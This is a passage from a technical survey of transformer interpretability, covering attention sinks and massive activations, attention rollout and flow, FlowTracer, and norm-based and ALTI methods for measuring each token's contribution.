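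Gu and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a different method. They replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a weight independently of the others. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink on the first token dropped from 45% to about 2%, while the loss rose slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. When they rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to 1 in a smaller model, the sinks came back.

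The causal mask helps explain why the sink is usually the first token, which is the only one that every position can attend to. Kaul and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model without the mask for the first ten tokens, so that every position could attend to all ten. One token still dominated, but it was the fifth. In a similar experiment with a short unmasked prefix, Gu and colleagues also found a single sink within the prefix, though not always at its start. The mask therefore seems to limit which tokens can become the sink, but neither experiment explains why the fifth token became the sink in the GPT-2 model.

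Very large numbers in the residual stream then turn the chosen token into a default target for attention. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) define these "massive activations" as entries larger than 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. For one short text in Llama 2 7B, four of about 40,000 entries met this definition. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2. All four were in the same two dimensions of the vectors for the first token and the first period.

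These entries affect attention because most current models rescale the vector at every position to a fixed length before each attention and feed-forward block. Suppose two of the 4,096 entries in a Llama 2 7B vector have that model's average massive values, 2,557 and −1,507, and the rest are 0.2. Rescaling divides everything by about 46, which leaves 55 and −32 in the two large entries and 0.004 in the others. If all the entries were 0.2, each would become 1. The massive entries therefore make the rest of the vector negligible, and the attention block receives almost the same input no matter what the first word was. This gives the token a nearly constant key, and a head can learn queries that match it.

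In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key is shorter than the other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, which is enough to give it the highest score. When they fed models the same token repeatedly, all the tokens had identical vectors and therefore massive activations, and the attention sink on the first token disappeared in the Llama and Mistral models. With random tokens, 91% of heads in Llama 3 8B still had a sink.

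Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the massive activations to one or two early blocks, mainly feed-forward ones. For an affected entry, the output of such a block is roughly

λ (s · h)²

where h is the rescaled input vector, s is a direction that the affected entries share, and λ is a very large constant. Because of the square, a vector that lines up twice as well with s produces four times the output. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward block of layer 2 adds the massive values to the residual stream and that of layer 31 cancels them.

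In the same model, Sun, Chen and colleagues found that attention concentrated on the two affected tokens from layer 3 onward. Setting the massive activations to zero where they first appear cut average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, but setting them to their average over other texts changed almost nothing. So the model depends on these activations but doesn't use them to store information about the text. The two tokens also make a nearly identical contribution to the attention output at every position. A high weight on such a token is therefore almost no evidence of which parts of the input influenced the result.

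Attention sinks often arise through massive activations, but they can occur without them, as in Pythia 410M. Sun, Canziani and colleagues report that changing the normalization can suppress massive activations while the sinks remain. They could suppress either the activations or the sinks without harming language modelling.

### When sinks appear in training

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. The sink emerged between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then grew stronger. By the end, 18% of heads had a sink on the first token, a far smaller share than in the large public models. A smaller learning rate delayed and weakened the sink, and with too little training data it didn't form.

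Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had a less regular effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18% to 41%, while the loss got slightly worse. At 5.0 the model trained badly and had almost no sinks. Sinks therefore tend to appear when training succeeds, but a model with more of them isn't necessarily better.

Changing the training texts can move the sink. When the team put random tokens in the first two places of every training text, the sink shifted mostly to the second token. When they put one fixed token in the second or third place, the sink moved to that token. Instruction tuning makes less difference. The share of sink heads was 92% in the base version of Llama 2 7B and 93% in the chat version, though in Mistral 7B it fell from 97% to 88%.

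### Periods and line breaks

In some models, the first token is the only sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations only at the first token in GPT-2 and Llama 2 13B. In Llama 2 7B, they also found them at the first period or line break, and in Mistral 7B and Llama 2 70B, also at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of". The team suggests that models use tokens with little meaning because overwriting their vectors loses little information, which is plausible but untested in their work.

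Yu and colleagues counted sinks in the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 1,800 texts from 18 datasets. A token passed their cutoff in about 3.4 million cases. The marker at the start of the text accounted for 48% of these, periods for 29% and line breaks for 19%. The word "Answer" made up about 1%, probably because it was part of the prompts. The sinks were mostly in the middle layers. The first two layers spread attention more evenly, and the last concentrated on nearby tokens.

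They also reduced the attention to sinks later in the text, one head at a time, and gave the difference to the other tokens. Accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test rose in about 77% of cases, and the worst drop was 0.39%. This result is compatible with the collapse that followed when Sun, Chen and colleagues zeroed the massive activations, because zeroing them affected every later layer and included the first token, while this change adjusted the later sinks in a single head.

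### How the favoured tokens change with depth

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LayerCake*, sorted the tokens of each TruthfulQA question into punctuation, content words and function words such as "what" and "the". They then measured how much attention the first token of the answer gave to each group in the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B, numbered from 0:

- In layers 0 to 4, punctuation received the most attention.
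- In layers 5 to 16, attention shifted toward content words.
- In layers 17 to 27, the share of content words declined.
- In layers 28 to 31, it rose again.

Function words received little attention throughout, though they aren't rare. In "What is the most popular sport in Japan?", for example, four of the ten tokens are function words and four are content words, so attention spread evenly across the tokens would give each group 40%.

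The punctuation group includes the marker at the start of the text, so its high share of attention in the early layers is partly due to the sink. In the Japan example, the marker drew strong attention in nearly all layers. This is consistent with the finding that sinks dominate the middle layers of the same model if content words gained a larger share of the attention that didn't go to the sink. The cancellation of the massive activations can't explain the whole rise in the late layers, because only the last of those four layers comes after it.

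To test whether the attention mattered, Wu and colleagues blocked it for one group and one range of layers at a time and measured accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. Accuracy fell most when they blocked attention in the early layers. Blocking punctuation lowered it more than blocking content words, and blocking function words hardly changed it. But they acknowledge that blocking punctuation also blocks the start marker, so the drop may come from losing the sink rather than commas and periods. The comparisons are also uneven, because the ranges contain between 4 and 12 layers and the groups differ in size. The test shows that the early layers depend heavily on the punctuation group, but it doesn't show that the late return to content words is important.

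Liao and Vargas (2024), in *Extending Token Computation for LLM Reasoning*, report nearly the opposite order. In a 7-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned on structured conversations, the early layers attended to meaningful tokens, and the middle layers concentrated on "is", "the" and line breaks. Part of the difference may arise because they looked at attention maps for whole conversations, while Wu and colleagues followed one query position. Fine-tuning on text full of line breaks may explain more of it.

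Liao and Vargas also removed attention to these most-attended prompt tokens in layers 4 to 8, and in a separate test removed attention to all the other prompt tokens. The model could still converse coherently in both cases, so a high attention weight on a token in those layers didn't mean that the model needed it. They give no scores for these tests. The order of token types in Llama 2 7B is therefore better supported than any general rule about how the most-attended tokens change with depth.

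### Heads that copy what they attend to

Retrieval heads attend most to the token in the context that the model is about to copy into its output. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) introduced these heads using the needle-in-a-haystack test. In this test, the model must answer a question using a short statement, the needle, hidden in a long text of unrelated passages.

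*From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) gives the rule for detecting these heads. At each step of the answer, a head counts as copying a token if it gives that token its highest weight, the model generates the same token, and the token lies inside the needle. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copies, so a head that copies six of ten tokens scores 0.6. A head that always attends most to the first token of the text scores 0, however large the weight.

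Unlike the other rules, this one ties attention to the output. A match still doesn't prove that the head caused the output, because another head could have supplied the same token. Models derived from a common base by chat tuning or training on longer texts use the same retrieval heads as the base, so these heads aren't an accident of one training run.

The rule misses heads that find relevant text without repeating it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) makes this criticism, citing paraphrase and reasoning over the context as examples. If the needle is "The shop opens at noon" and the model answers "12 o'clock", a head that found the right place could score 0.

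### Designs that weaken the sink

Several newer designs give heads another way to contribute little. The learned score in GPT OSS works like the extra 1 in Kaul and colleagues' softmax. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary softmax and multiplies each head's output by a gate, a set of values between 0 and 1 computed from the current token. When these values are near 0, the head adds almost nothing, regardless of which tokens it attended to.

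The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention across layers from 46.7% to 4.8%. In layer 21, where the sink was especially strong, the share fell from 83% to 4%. Performance improved slightly. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 3.5 trillion tokens scored 59.6 on MMLU with the gate, compared with 59.1 without it.

Massive activations still appear when only some of the attention layers are replaced. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that mix full-attention layers with linear attention, a variant that omits the softmax and takes less compute. In the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the massive activations appeared at "Summer" and the first period. With few full-attention layers, they formed separate spikes just before each one. With more such layers, the spikes merged into the long plateau seen in ordinary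 models. This is only one example text, but Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations at the same two tokens when they ran it through Llama 2 7B.

Gated models also make it easier to see where the rest of the attention goes. In the last layer of the model Qiu and colleagues examined, attention tended to concentrate on individual tokens even without the gate, and the gate strengthened this tendency. So, at least in that model, the last layer's narrow attention isn't a side effect of a sink on the first token.

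## Tracing attention paths through all layers

To estimate how much of the information at a position in a later layer came from a particular input token, a researcher has to follow the attention weights back through all the earlier layers. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed two ways to do this, attention rollout and attention flow. Both use only the recorded attention weights, so they work on almost any transformer but miss any influence the weights don't show.

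### Attention rollout

Rollout extends the idea of a virtual attention head from pairs of heads to whole layers:

1. In each layer, average the attention matrices of all heads to get one matrix, W.
2. Mix W half and half with the identity matrix I, in which every position attends only to itself: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the mixed matrices of all layers: R = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1).

Row i of R estimates how much each input token contributes to position i after layer L, and each row sums to 1. The matrix product multiplies the weights along every route from a token to the position and adds up the results.

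The identity matrix represents the residual connection, which carries a position's existing vector forward. If the attention block's output were Wx, a weighted average of the vectors it reads, the layer would produce x + Wx, or (W + I)x. Each row of W + I sums to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema halve the matrix to make each row sum to 1. The equal split between attention and the residual connection comes from this normalization rather than from a measurement. In a real model, the attention output can have a much smaller or larger norm than the vector it is added to.

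### Attention flow

Attention flow starts from the same mixed matrices but treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe. For a route with weights of 0.5 and 0.6, rollout multiplies them to get 0.3, while flow takes the smaller, 0.5. Routes that share a connection also share its capacity, so their flows can't simply be added. A maximum-flow algorithm finds the largest total that can pass between an input token and the chosen position. The algorithm runs separately for each input token, so the scores don't have to sum to 1.

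Flow takes far more computation than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that computing time grows as dn² for rollout and d²n⁴ for flow, where n is the number of tokens in the text and d is the number of layers in the model. Doubling the length of the text makes rollout take about 4 times as long and flow about 16 times as long.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that attention flow has a firm basis in game theory because flows are Shapley values. A member's Shapley value is its share of a group's payoff, calculated by averaging what it adds over every order in which the members could join. The argument holds only if each token contributes the same amount no matter which other tokens have already joined.

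*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. Suppose two tokens each connect to a third position with a capacity of 0.5, and only 0.5 can leave that position. Either token can send 0.5 on its own, but together they can also send only 0.5, so whichever joins second adds nothing. Each token's Shapley value is therefore 0.25, half of its separately computed flow. Metzger and colleagues avoid this mismatch by defining the group's payoff as the sum of the separate flows. Each flow is then a Shapley value by definition, which they call trivial. In either version the payoff is an amount of attention flow, so calling a token's flow a Shapley value doesn't show that the token influenced the model's prediction.

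### The tests of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small encoder with six layers of eight heads each. They built it from GPT-2's blocks but removed the causal mask, and trained it to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. The model made its prediction from an extra classification token and was right 96% of the time.

To estimate how much each word mattered, they replaced the words one at a time with a marker for an unknown word and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared the ranking of words by this "blank-out" score with the ranking by attention from the classification token. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. These are the averages over 2,000 sentences:

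| Method | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow both ranked the words much better than raw attention did. But raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single word, did almost as well as rollout through all six layers. The correlations with gradients were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow in the last layer, and 0.53 for raw attention in the first. So rollout mostly recovered the accuracy that raw attention lost in later layers, and only flow, measured against gradients, clearly improved on raw attention in the first layer.

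The advantage almost disappeared in a second model, a version of DistilBERT fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. On 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT filled in "his" or "her" in two sentences. Flow was consistent with the model's choice in both sentences and rollout in one, but two sentences are too few to rank the methods.

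Scores that correlate well overall can still fail to show which word determined the model's answer in a particular sentence. In one example, the subject was "article" and the plural noun "systems" came just before the missing verb. The model correctly chose a singular verb, and changing "article" to "articles" made it choose a plural one. Both methods gave high scores to both nouns, so the scores alone did not show which of the two plausible nouns determined the verb.

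In the example sentences, the small encoder's raw attention weights were almost uniform above the third layer. Abnar and Zuidema suggest that this apparent breadth may arise because the vectors at all positions carry similar information deep in the model, so it matters less where a head attends. The rollout patterns became more distinct with depth, so in this model, nearly uniform attention in the upper layers went together with uneven dependence on the input words.

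### Three tokens in a decoder

The causal mask changes the result. For example, suppose a decoder has two layers, a text has three tokens, and every position attends evenly to the tokens it can see. The first position has an attention weight of 1 on itself, the second has 0.5 on each of the first two tokens, and the third has 0.33 on each of the three tokens.

Leave out the identity matrix for now. Information from the first token can reach the third position in the second layer by way of any of the three positions, so its share is

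0.33 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.50 + 0.33 × 0.33 = 0.61

The second token can pass only through the second and third positions, which gives 0.28. The third token can only stay where it is, which gives 0.11. With the identity matrix mixed in, the third position keeps 0.67 of its own content in each layer and takes 0.17 from each of the other two. The table also shows the flow scores, calculated from the same weights:

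| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout without identity | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Rollout with identity | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Flow without identity | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Flow with identity | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Without the identity matrix, the first token's rollout score is more than five times the third token's, even though every head in both layers gives equal weight to all the tokens the mask allows. The difference comes entirely from the mask. Adding the identity matrix moves the third token from last place to first. If r is the share that a position keeps through the residual connection, the first and third tokens tie at r = √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The conventional value of 0.5 is only slightly higher, and r is not measured, so a modest error in it can change which token ranks first.

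Before training, a model's attention is roughly even, because random queries and keys don't systematically favor any token. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives exact formulas for even attention with any number of tokens and layers, and they match the rollout numbers above.

The first token's share grows with depth. With twelve layers and the same half-and-half mix, the three shares become 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves that influence in causal attention converges on the first token as layers are added. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) found in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that rollout matches the influence of tokens in real decoders much more closely when the residual share is measured in each layer than when it is fixed at half.

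### Correcting for the mask

Abnar and Zuidema warned about this problem themselves. They tested only encoders without a causal mask and expected both methods to favour the first tokens in a decoder. They recommended that anyone using either method on a decoder first adjust for how many tokens each position can attend to, but they gave no formula.

One way to follow the advice is to divide each rollout score by the score that even attention would produce with the same mask, depth and residual share. Suppose a trained two-layer model gives three tokens scores of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, so the first token seems to matter more than the second. Even attention would give them 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. Dividing the model's scores by these gives 1.25, 1.27 and 0.68. The first two tokens both score about a quarter more than they would under even attention, and the third scores less.

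Metzger and colleagues propose that corrected flow should have positional independence, meaning that if every connection in the network has the same capacity c, every token's score should also be c. In a network with at least two layers, the uncorrected flow from token m to the position that predicts token n is then (n − m) × c, because it can pass through each of the n − m positions from m to n − 1. Dividing by n − m would satisfy the condition. For the three tokens in the example, the divisors are 3, 2 and 1. The flow scores become 0.33 for every token without the identity matrix, and 0.17, 0.17 and 0.67 with it, which are the same as the third position's mixed weights in a single layer. Either way, the mask no longer gives the first token an advantage over the second.

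However, the paper prints a different divisor, 1 + (O − (n − m)) − m, where O is the number of tokens in the network. The m cancels out, leaving 1 + O − n, so every source token gets the same divisor and the correction can't change their ranking. When token n is the last one in the network, the divisor is 1 and the correction has no effect. The formula may be a misprint, and the software that Metzger and colleagues built may use another one. Anyone who applies their method to a decoder should first check which formula the software uses.

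They found that the first token contributed most to the flow in GPT-2 and in DialoGPT, a related model trained on Reddit conversations, regardless of the input. They suggest that DialoGPT may have learned this from very short Reddit posts. An attention sink is a more likely cause, since the same thing happened in GPT-2. The contributions of the other tokens did change. For example, when GPT-2 predicted "doctor" while continuing "My name is John, my profession is", flow shifted heavily toward "profession".

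Correcting for the causal mask doesn't remove the effect of an attention sink. If every later position in GPT-2 small put 57% of its attention, the average share, on the first token in each of the twelve layers, half-and-half rollout would attribute 98% of the final position's content to that token. Evenly spread attention would give the token a much smaller share in a long text, so its corrected score would still be very high.

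### FlowTracer and paths toward an answer

FlowTracer, a method from *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, follows attention toward a chosen part of the output. It is meant to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and is rewarded when its final answer is correct. The reward alone doesn't show which of the hundreds or thousands of tokens in a solution led to the answer.

The method builds a graph with one node for each token, whereas rollout has one for each token in each layer. The connection from token i to a later token k has the weight W(i, k), which is the attention that k gives to i, averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers. Much of this attention leads to tokens that have no further effect on the answer. FlowTracer therefore gives each token a value h, which measures how strongly it connects to the answer along all possible routes. Answer tokens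 connect to an end node with h = 1. For every other token,

h(i) = Σ W(i, k) h(k)

where the sum runs over all later tokens. The new weight of each connection is

W′(i, k) = W(i, k) h(k) / h(i)

The new weights out of a token sum to 1 because h(i) is the sum of their numerators. The flow leaving a token therefore equals the flow entering it, and connections that never lead to the answer get a weight of 0. The reweighting resembles Doob's h-transform, a technique from probability theory for studying a random process given that it ends in a particular place.

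For example, suppose a question token connects to two intermediate tokens, B and C, with a weight of 0.5 each. B connects to the answer token with a weight of 0.4, and C with a weight of 0.1. If the answer token has h = 1, then h is 0.4 for B, 0.1 for C and 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25 for the question token. The question token's new weights are 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8 to B and 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2 to C. B therefore carries four times as much flow as C, even though their original weights from the question token were equal.

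In its last step, FlowTracer sends one unit of flow from the question tokens to the answer and records how much passes through each token. In Qwen3-4B's solutions to school mathematics problems, the tokens with the most flow were usually punctuation, line breaks, variable names and operators. Ordinary nouns and verbs usually carried little.

The team checked whether these tokens mattered by blocking attention to 20% of the tokens and having the model generate the rest again. The final answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the tokens with the most flow, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens, and 14.9% when they blocked the tokens with the least flow. Flow therefore helps identify which tokens affect the answer. But many high-flow tokens are punctuation and line breaks, which can also serve as sinks, so the changes in the answer might partly come from disturbing the sinks. The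 team didn't test blocking the tokens with the highest raw attention, which would have shown whether tracing paths identifies important tokens better than raw attention does.

The training experiments did include such a comparison. The baseline was GRPO, a method that samples several solutions to each problem and rewards or penalizes all the tokens of a solution equally, depending on how it compares with the others. FlowTracer multiplies the training signal by 1.5 for the 40% of tokens with the most flow. The team also tried emphasizing random tokens and those with the highest attention scores. The table gives the average percentage scores on five mathematics benchmarks:

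| Model and maximum length | GRPO | Random tokens | High attention | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 1K tokens | 37.1 | 37.2 | 38.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, 8K tokens | 44.8 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 48.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, 1K tokens | 39.4 | 39.6 | 41.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8K tokens | 50.3 | 50.9 | 50.9 | 52.5 |

FlowTracer gained 2 to 4 points over GRPO, and the simpler attention score achieved between a quarter and two thirds of that gain. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 52.6% to 63.2% with FlowTracer and to 60.4% with the attention score. Tracing whole paths helped, but much of the benefit came from attention alone. The extra computation took only 2.1% to 4.5% of the training time.

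The exact flow values were much less useful than the ranking. When the team weighted each token of Qwen3-4B by its raw flow, the average fell to 28.7%, compared with GRPO's 37.1%, because a few tokens carried most of the flow. Doubling the signal for the top 40% of tokens also lowered the average, to 33.3%. The team compared these settings on the same benchmarks as the main results, so the reported gain may be somewhat overstated.

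For choosing which tokens to emphasize in training, attention from the middle layers gave better results than attention from the early layers, the late layers or all layers together.

Merging the layers also loses the order in which tokens attend to each other. Suppose token B attends to A only in layer 20, while C attends to B only in layer 14. C cannot receive anything from A through B, because B receives nothing from A until six layers later. FlowTracer would still count a route from A through B to C if both layers fall within the range it averages. Rollout and flow keep the layers separate, so they don't count such routes. The better training results show that FlowTracer's ranking is useful, but they don't establish that information took the routes in its graph.

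### What the weights leave out

Rollout, flow and FlowTracer all use attention weights to estimate how much information moves. They ignore the value vectors, so a token can get a high score even if its value vector is tiny. They also can't distinguish contributions that oppose each other, because attention weights are never negative. If one token raises the probability of "are" and another lowers it by the same amount, a path method would give both tokens positive scores even though their effects cancel.

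Rollout also omits the feed-forward blocks. Chowdhury leaves them out of the formulas for untrained models because they add no paths between tokens, but they can still change the information carried along existing paths. A feed-forward block might erase what a position received from one token and amplify what it received from another, while rollout would leave both shares unchanged. The massive activations at the first token in Llama 2 7B are an extreme case, because rollout would attribute everything that later heads read there to the first word, although the word hardly affects what they receive.

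Averaging the heads hides specialized routes. Suppose each layer has twelve heads, and in two successive layers one head puts all its weight on the next step of a route while the other eleven put none on it. The average weight of each step is 1/12, which drops to 1/24 after mixing with the identity matrix. Rollout then scores the whole route at 1/576, or less than 0.2%, even if the route carries the information that determines the output.

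Several methods partly address the problem of averaging across heads. To study one head, Abnar and Zuidema multiply its matrix by the rollout of all the layers below, with the heads in those layers averaged. This keeps heads distinct only in the layer being studied. *Decomposed Attention Fusion in MLLMs for Training-Free Video Reasoning Segmentation* (2025) adapts rollout to models that process video and text, and gives more weight to heads that attend strongly to the images. *Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visual tool for BERT that works backwards from the classification token, picks out the most attended words in each layer and shows which heads attended to them. The tool avoids averaging, but the user has to interpret the result.

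Metzger and colleagues also traced individual heads, and one example shows what the average can miss. They had RoBERTa, an encoder related to BERT, classify the sentiment of "John is a good killer". It rated the sentence negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji reduced this to 0.10 and made positive the most likely label, at 0.59. Yet in the averaged flow, the emoji scored low and "killer" still scored highest among the ordinary tokens. When they computed the flow for each head separately, they found heads with a flow of 1.0 to the emoji.

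## Measuring what each token contributes

A token with a large attention weight can still contribute little if its value vector is short, so several methods measure the weighted value vectors instead of the weights alone.

### Weights times value vectors

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write a head's output at position i as

output(i) = Σ w(i, j) f(j)

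where f(j) is the value vector of position j after the head's output matrix has transformed it. They measure the contribution of position j by the length, or norm, of its term, ‖w(i, j) f(j)‖.

They applied this to BERT-base, a 12-layer encoder, using 992 Wikipedia passages that averaged 122 tokens. Within a head, the length of f(j) typically varied by about 22% around its mean. Attention weights usually vary far more, so for ordinary tokens the weight probably still determines most of the contribution.

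BERT inserts a separator token after each passage. These separators draw the most attention, with many heads giving them a large weight, but they contribute little, much like the low-value sinks in decoders. The rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(j) was −0.69 for separators, so the more attention a separator received, the shorter its vector tended to be. The correlation was −0.25 for periods and commas and −0.06 for ordinary tokens.

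Common words also had shorter vectors in BERT. A word's rarity had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so an analysis of the weights alone would miss this pattern almost entirely.

Kobayashi and colleagues also tested the method on a German-to-English translation model, using attention to match each English word to its German counterpart. The matches based on norms agreed more closely with a human-made reference than those based on attention weights.

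### What a position keeps of its own

A head's output is only part of the vector that leaves the attention block, because the residual connection adds the position's existing vector. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, extended the calculation to this connection and to layer normalization, which rescales the result. For a vector y that is a sum of parts, normalization turns each part into

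g(part) = γ × (part − its mean) / s

where s is the standard deviation of the entries of the whole vector y, and γ is a learned scale for each entry. A learned constant vector completes the sum. The decomposition is exact as long as s keeps the value it had when the model ran. If you actually removed a part, s would change, so the size of a part doesn't tell you exactly what its removal would do.

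They summarized the result as a context-mixing ratio:

r = C / (C + S)

C is the length of everything a position receives from other tokens in the attention block, and S is the length of what it keeps of its own, through the residual connection and attention to itself. The table gives the average ratio for two encoders:

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97.1% | 95.8% |
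| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual share fixed at half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Weights, value vectors and the measured residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalization | 18.8% | 16.2% |

The residual connection makes the largest difference. The third row corresponds to the assumption behind attention rollout, which gives other tokens more than twice the share that the full calculation does. This error grows over many layers. If we treat the ratio as a share of content, a position in BERT-base that keeps 81% of its content in each of 12 layers ends with about 8% of the original, not counting anything that returns through other positions. With rollout's 51% per layer, it ends with 0.03%.

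The ratio was lower in deeper models, at 15% in BERT-large and 37% in the much shallower BERT-tiny. In its middle and later layers, BERT mixed relatively large amounts of context into masked words, which it has to predict. A decoder has to predict an unseen token at every position, so its ratio might be closer to the one for masked words, but the study covers only encoders. The ratio also doesn't measure how many tokens the context came from, so more mixing in later layers doesn't have to mean broader mixing.

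Unlike those two studies, *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes the feed-forward block. Its method, Value Zeroing, sets one token's value vector to zero in a layer and measures how much the layer's outputs at the other positions change. Because Value Zeroing changes the computation, it can also detect effects that the feed-forward block amplifies or suppresses.

### ALTI and ALTI-Logit

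Norms ignore direction. If one token contributes the vector (3, 0) and another contributes (−3, 0), each has a norm of 3, but together they add nothing. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) introduced ALTI, which instead measures how close each contribution is to the final sum. If y is the sum of the vectors z₁ to zₘ, then

proximity(z) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

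importance(z) = proximity(z) / sum of all proximities

The norm ‖ ‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. Suppose three tokens contribute (3, 0), (1, 2) and (−1, 0). Their sum is (3, 2), which has a norm of 5. The first two vectors are each at distance 2 from the sum, giving each a proximity of 3, while the third is at distance 6, giving it a proximity of 0. The tokens' importances are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If importance were measured by ordinary vector length, the third token would get 16% of the total, even though its vector points away from the sum.

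The rule works less well when large contributions partly cancel. In a single dimension, contributions of 10, −6 and 1 add up to 5. The 10 overshoots the sum by 5 and gets a proximity of 0. The −6 also gets 0, so the 1, the smallest contribution, gets all the importance. Such extreme cases should be rarer in vectors with thousands of entries, but an importance of 0 doesn't guarantee that removing the contribution would have no effect.

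ALTI calculates a matrix of importances for each layer and multiplies the matrices, as rollout does with attention weights. The result estimates how much of each input token is present at each position, but not whether the token raised or lowered the probability of the model's answer.

*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) adds that information with ALTI-Logit. A logit is the score a model gives a possible next token before turning the scores into probabilities. Let Δ(l, j) be the amount by which the vector that layer l's attention brings from position j to the last position changes the logit. Let M(l − 1; j, s) be the share of input token s in the vector at position j after layer l − 1, according to ALTI. The contribution of token s is then

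c(s) = Σ Δ(l, j) × M(l − 1; j, s)

where the sum runs over all layers l and positions j.

For example, take the text "The keys to the cabinet" and the next token "are". Suppose in one layer, attention from "cabinet" to the second "the" raises the logit of "are" by 2.0, and attention to "to" lowers it by 0.5. If "keys" accounts for 60% of the vector at "the" and 10% of the vector at "to", its contribution through this layer is 2.0 × 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.15. Judging by the attention weight, we would attribute the increase to "the", but ALTI-Logit attributes most of it to "keys".

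In one set of tests, GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL had to choose between an acceptable and an unacceptable continuation, and linguistic rules determined which earlier words were relevant. ALTI-Logit's scores agreed with those rules better than scores from common gradient-based methods or from erasing parts of the input. A simpler version that uses only the changes in the logits did about as well overall, but ALTI-Logit was better when the relevant words were far from the prediction. The models were considerably more likely to choose the wrong continuation when the relevant words contributed little.

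An attribution can agree with linguistic rules without being faithful to the model, since the model can reach the right answer in another way. ALTI-Logit also treats the attention weights and the normalization scaling as constants, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains in adapting the method to Llama models. It therefore gives no credit to a token whose only effect is to change where a later head attends.

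### Information Flow Routes

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use ALTI's importance formula to find the connections that matter for a single prediction. They represent the model as a graph with two nodes for each token in each layer, one for the vector after the attention block and one for the vector after the feed-forward block. The edges are the residual connections, the feed-forward blocks and the vectors that attention heads carry between positions. The algorithm works backwards:

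1. Start at the vector that produces the prediction, at the last position after the last layer.
2. Calculate the importance of every edge that leads directly into this node.
3. Keep the edges whose importance is above a threshold τ, along with the nodes they come from.
4. Do the same for each of those nodes, and continue down to the input tokens.

At a feed-forward block, only the residual vector and the block's output compete. At an attention block, there is a separate vector for every combination of head and source position. If position i attends to position j with weight w in head h, the importance is

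e(h, i, j) = importance(w × f(j), x(i))

where x(i) is the vector at position i after the attention block, and f(j) also includes the normalization before attention. Adding the values for all heads gives the importance of the edge from j to i. For a position's edge to itself, the method also adds the importance of the residual connection.

The importances of all edges into a node sum to 1, so the threshold limits how many can be kept. At τ = 0.04, which Ferrando and Voita used for GPT-2 Small examples, a node can keep at most 24 incoming edges. At 0.01, their setting for Llama 2, the limit is 99. Unlike rollout, the method doesn't multiply importances along a route. Three successive edges of 0.05 each would all exceed a threshold of 0.04, although their product is 0.000125.

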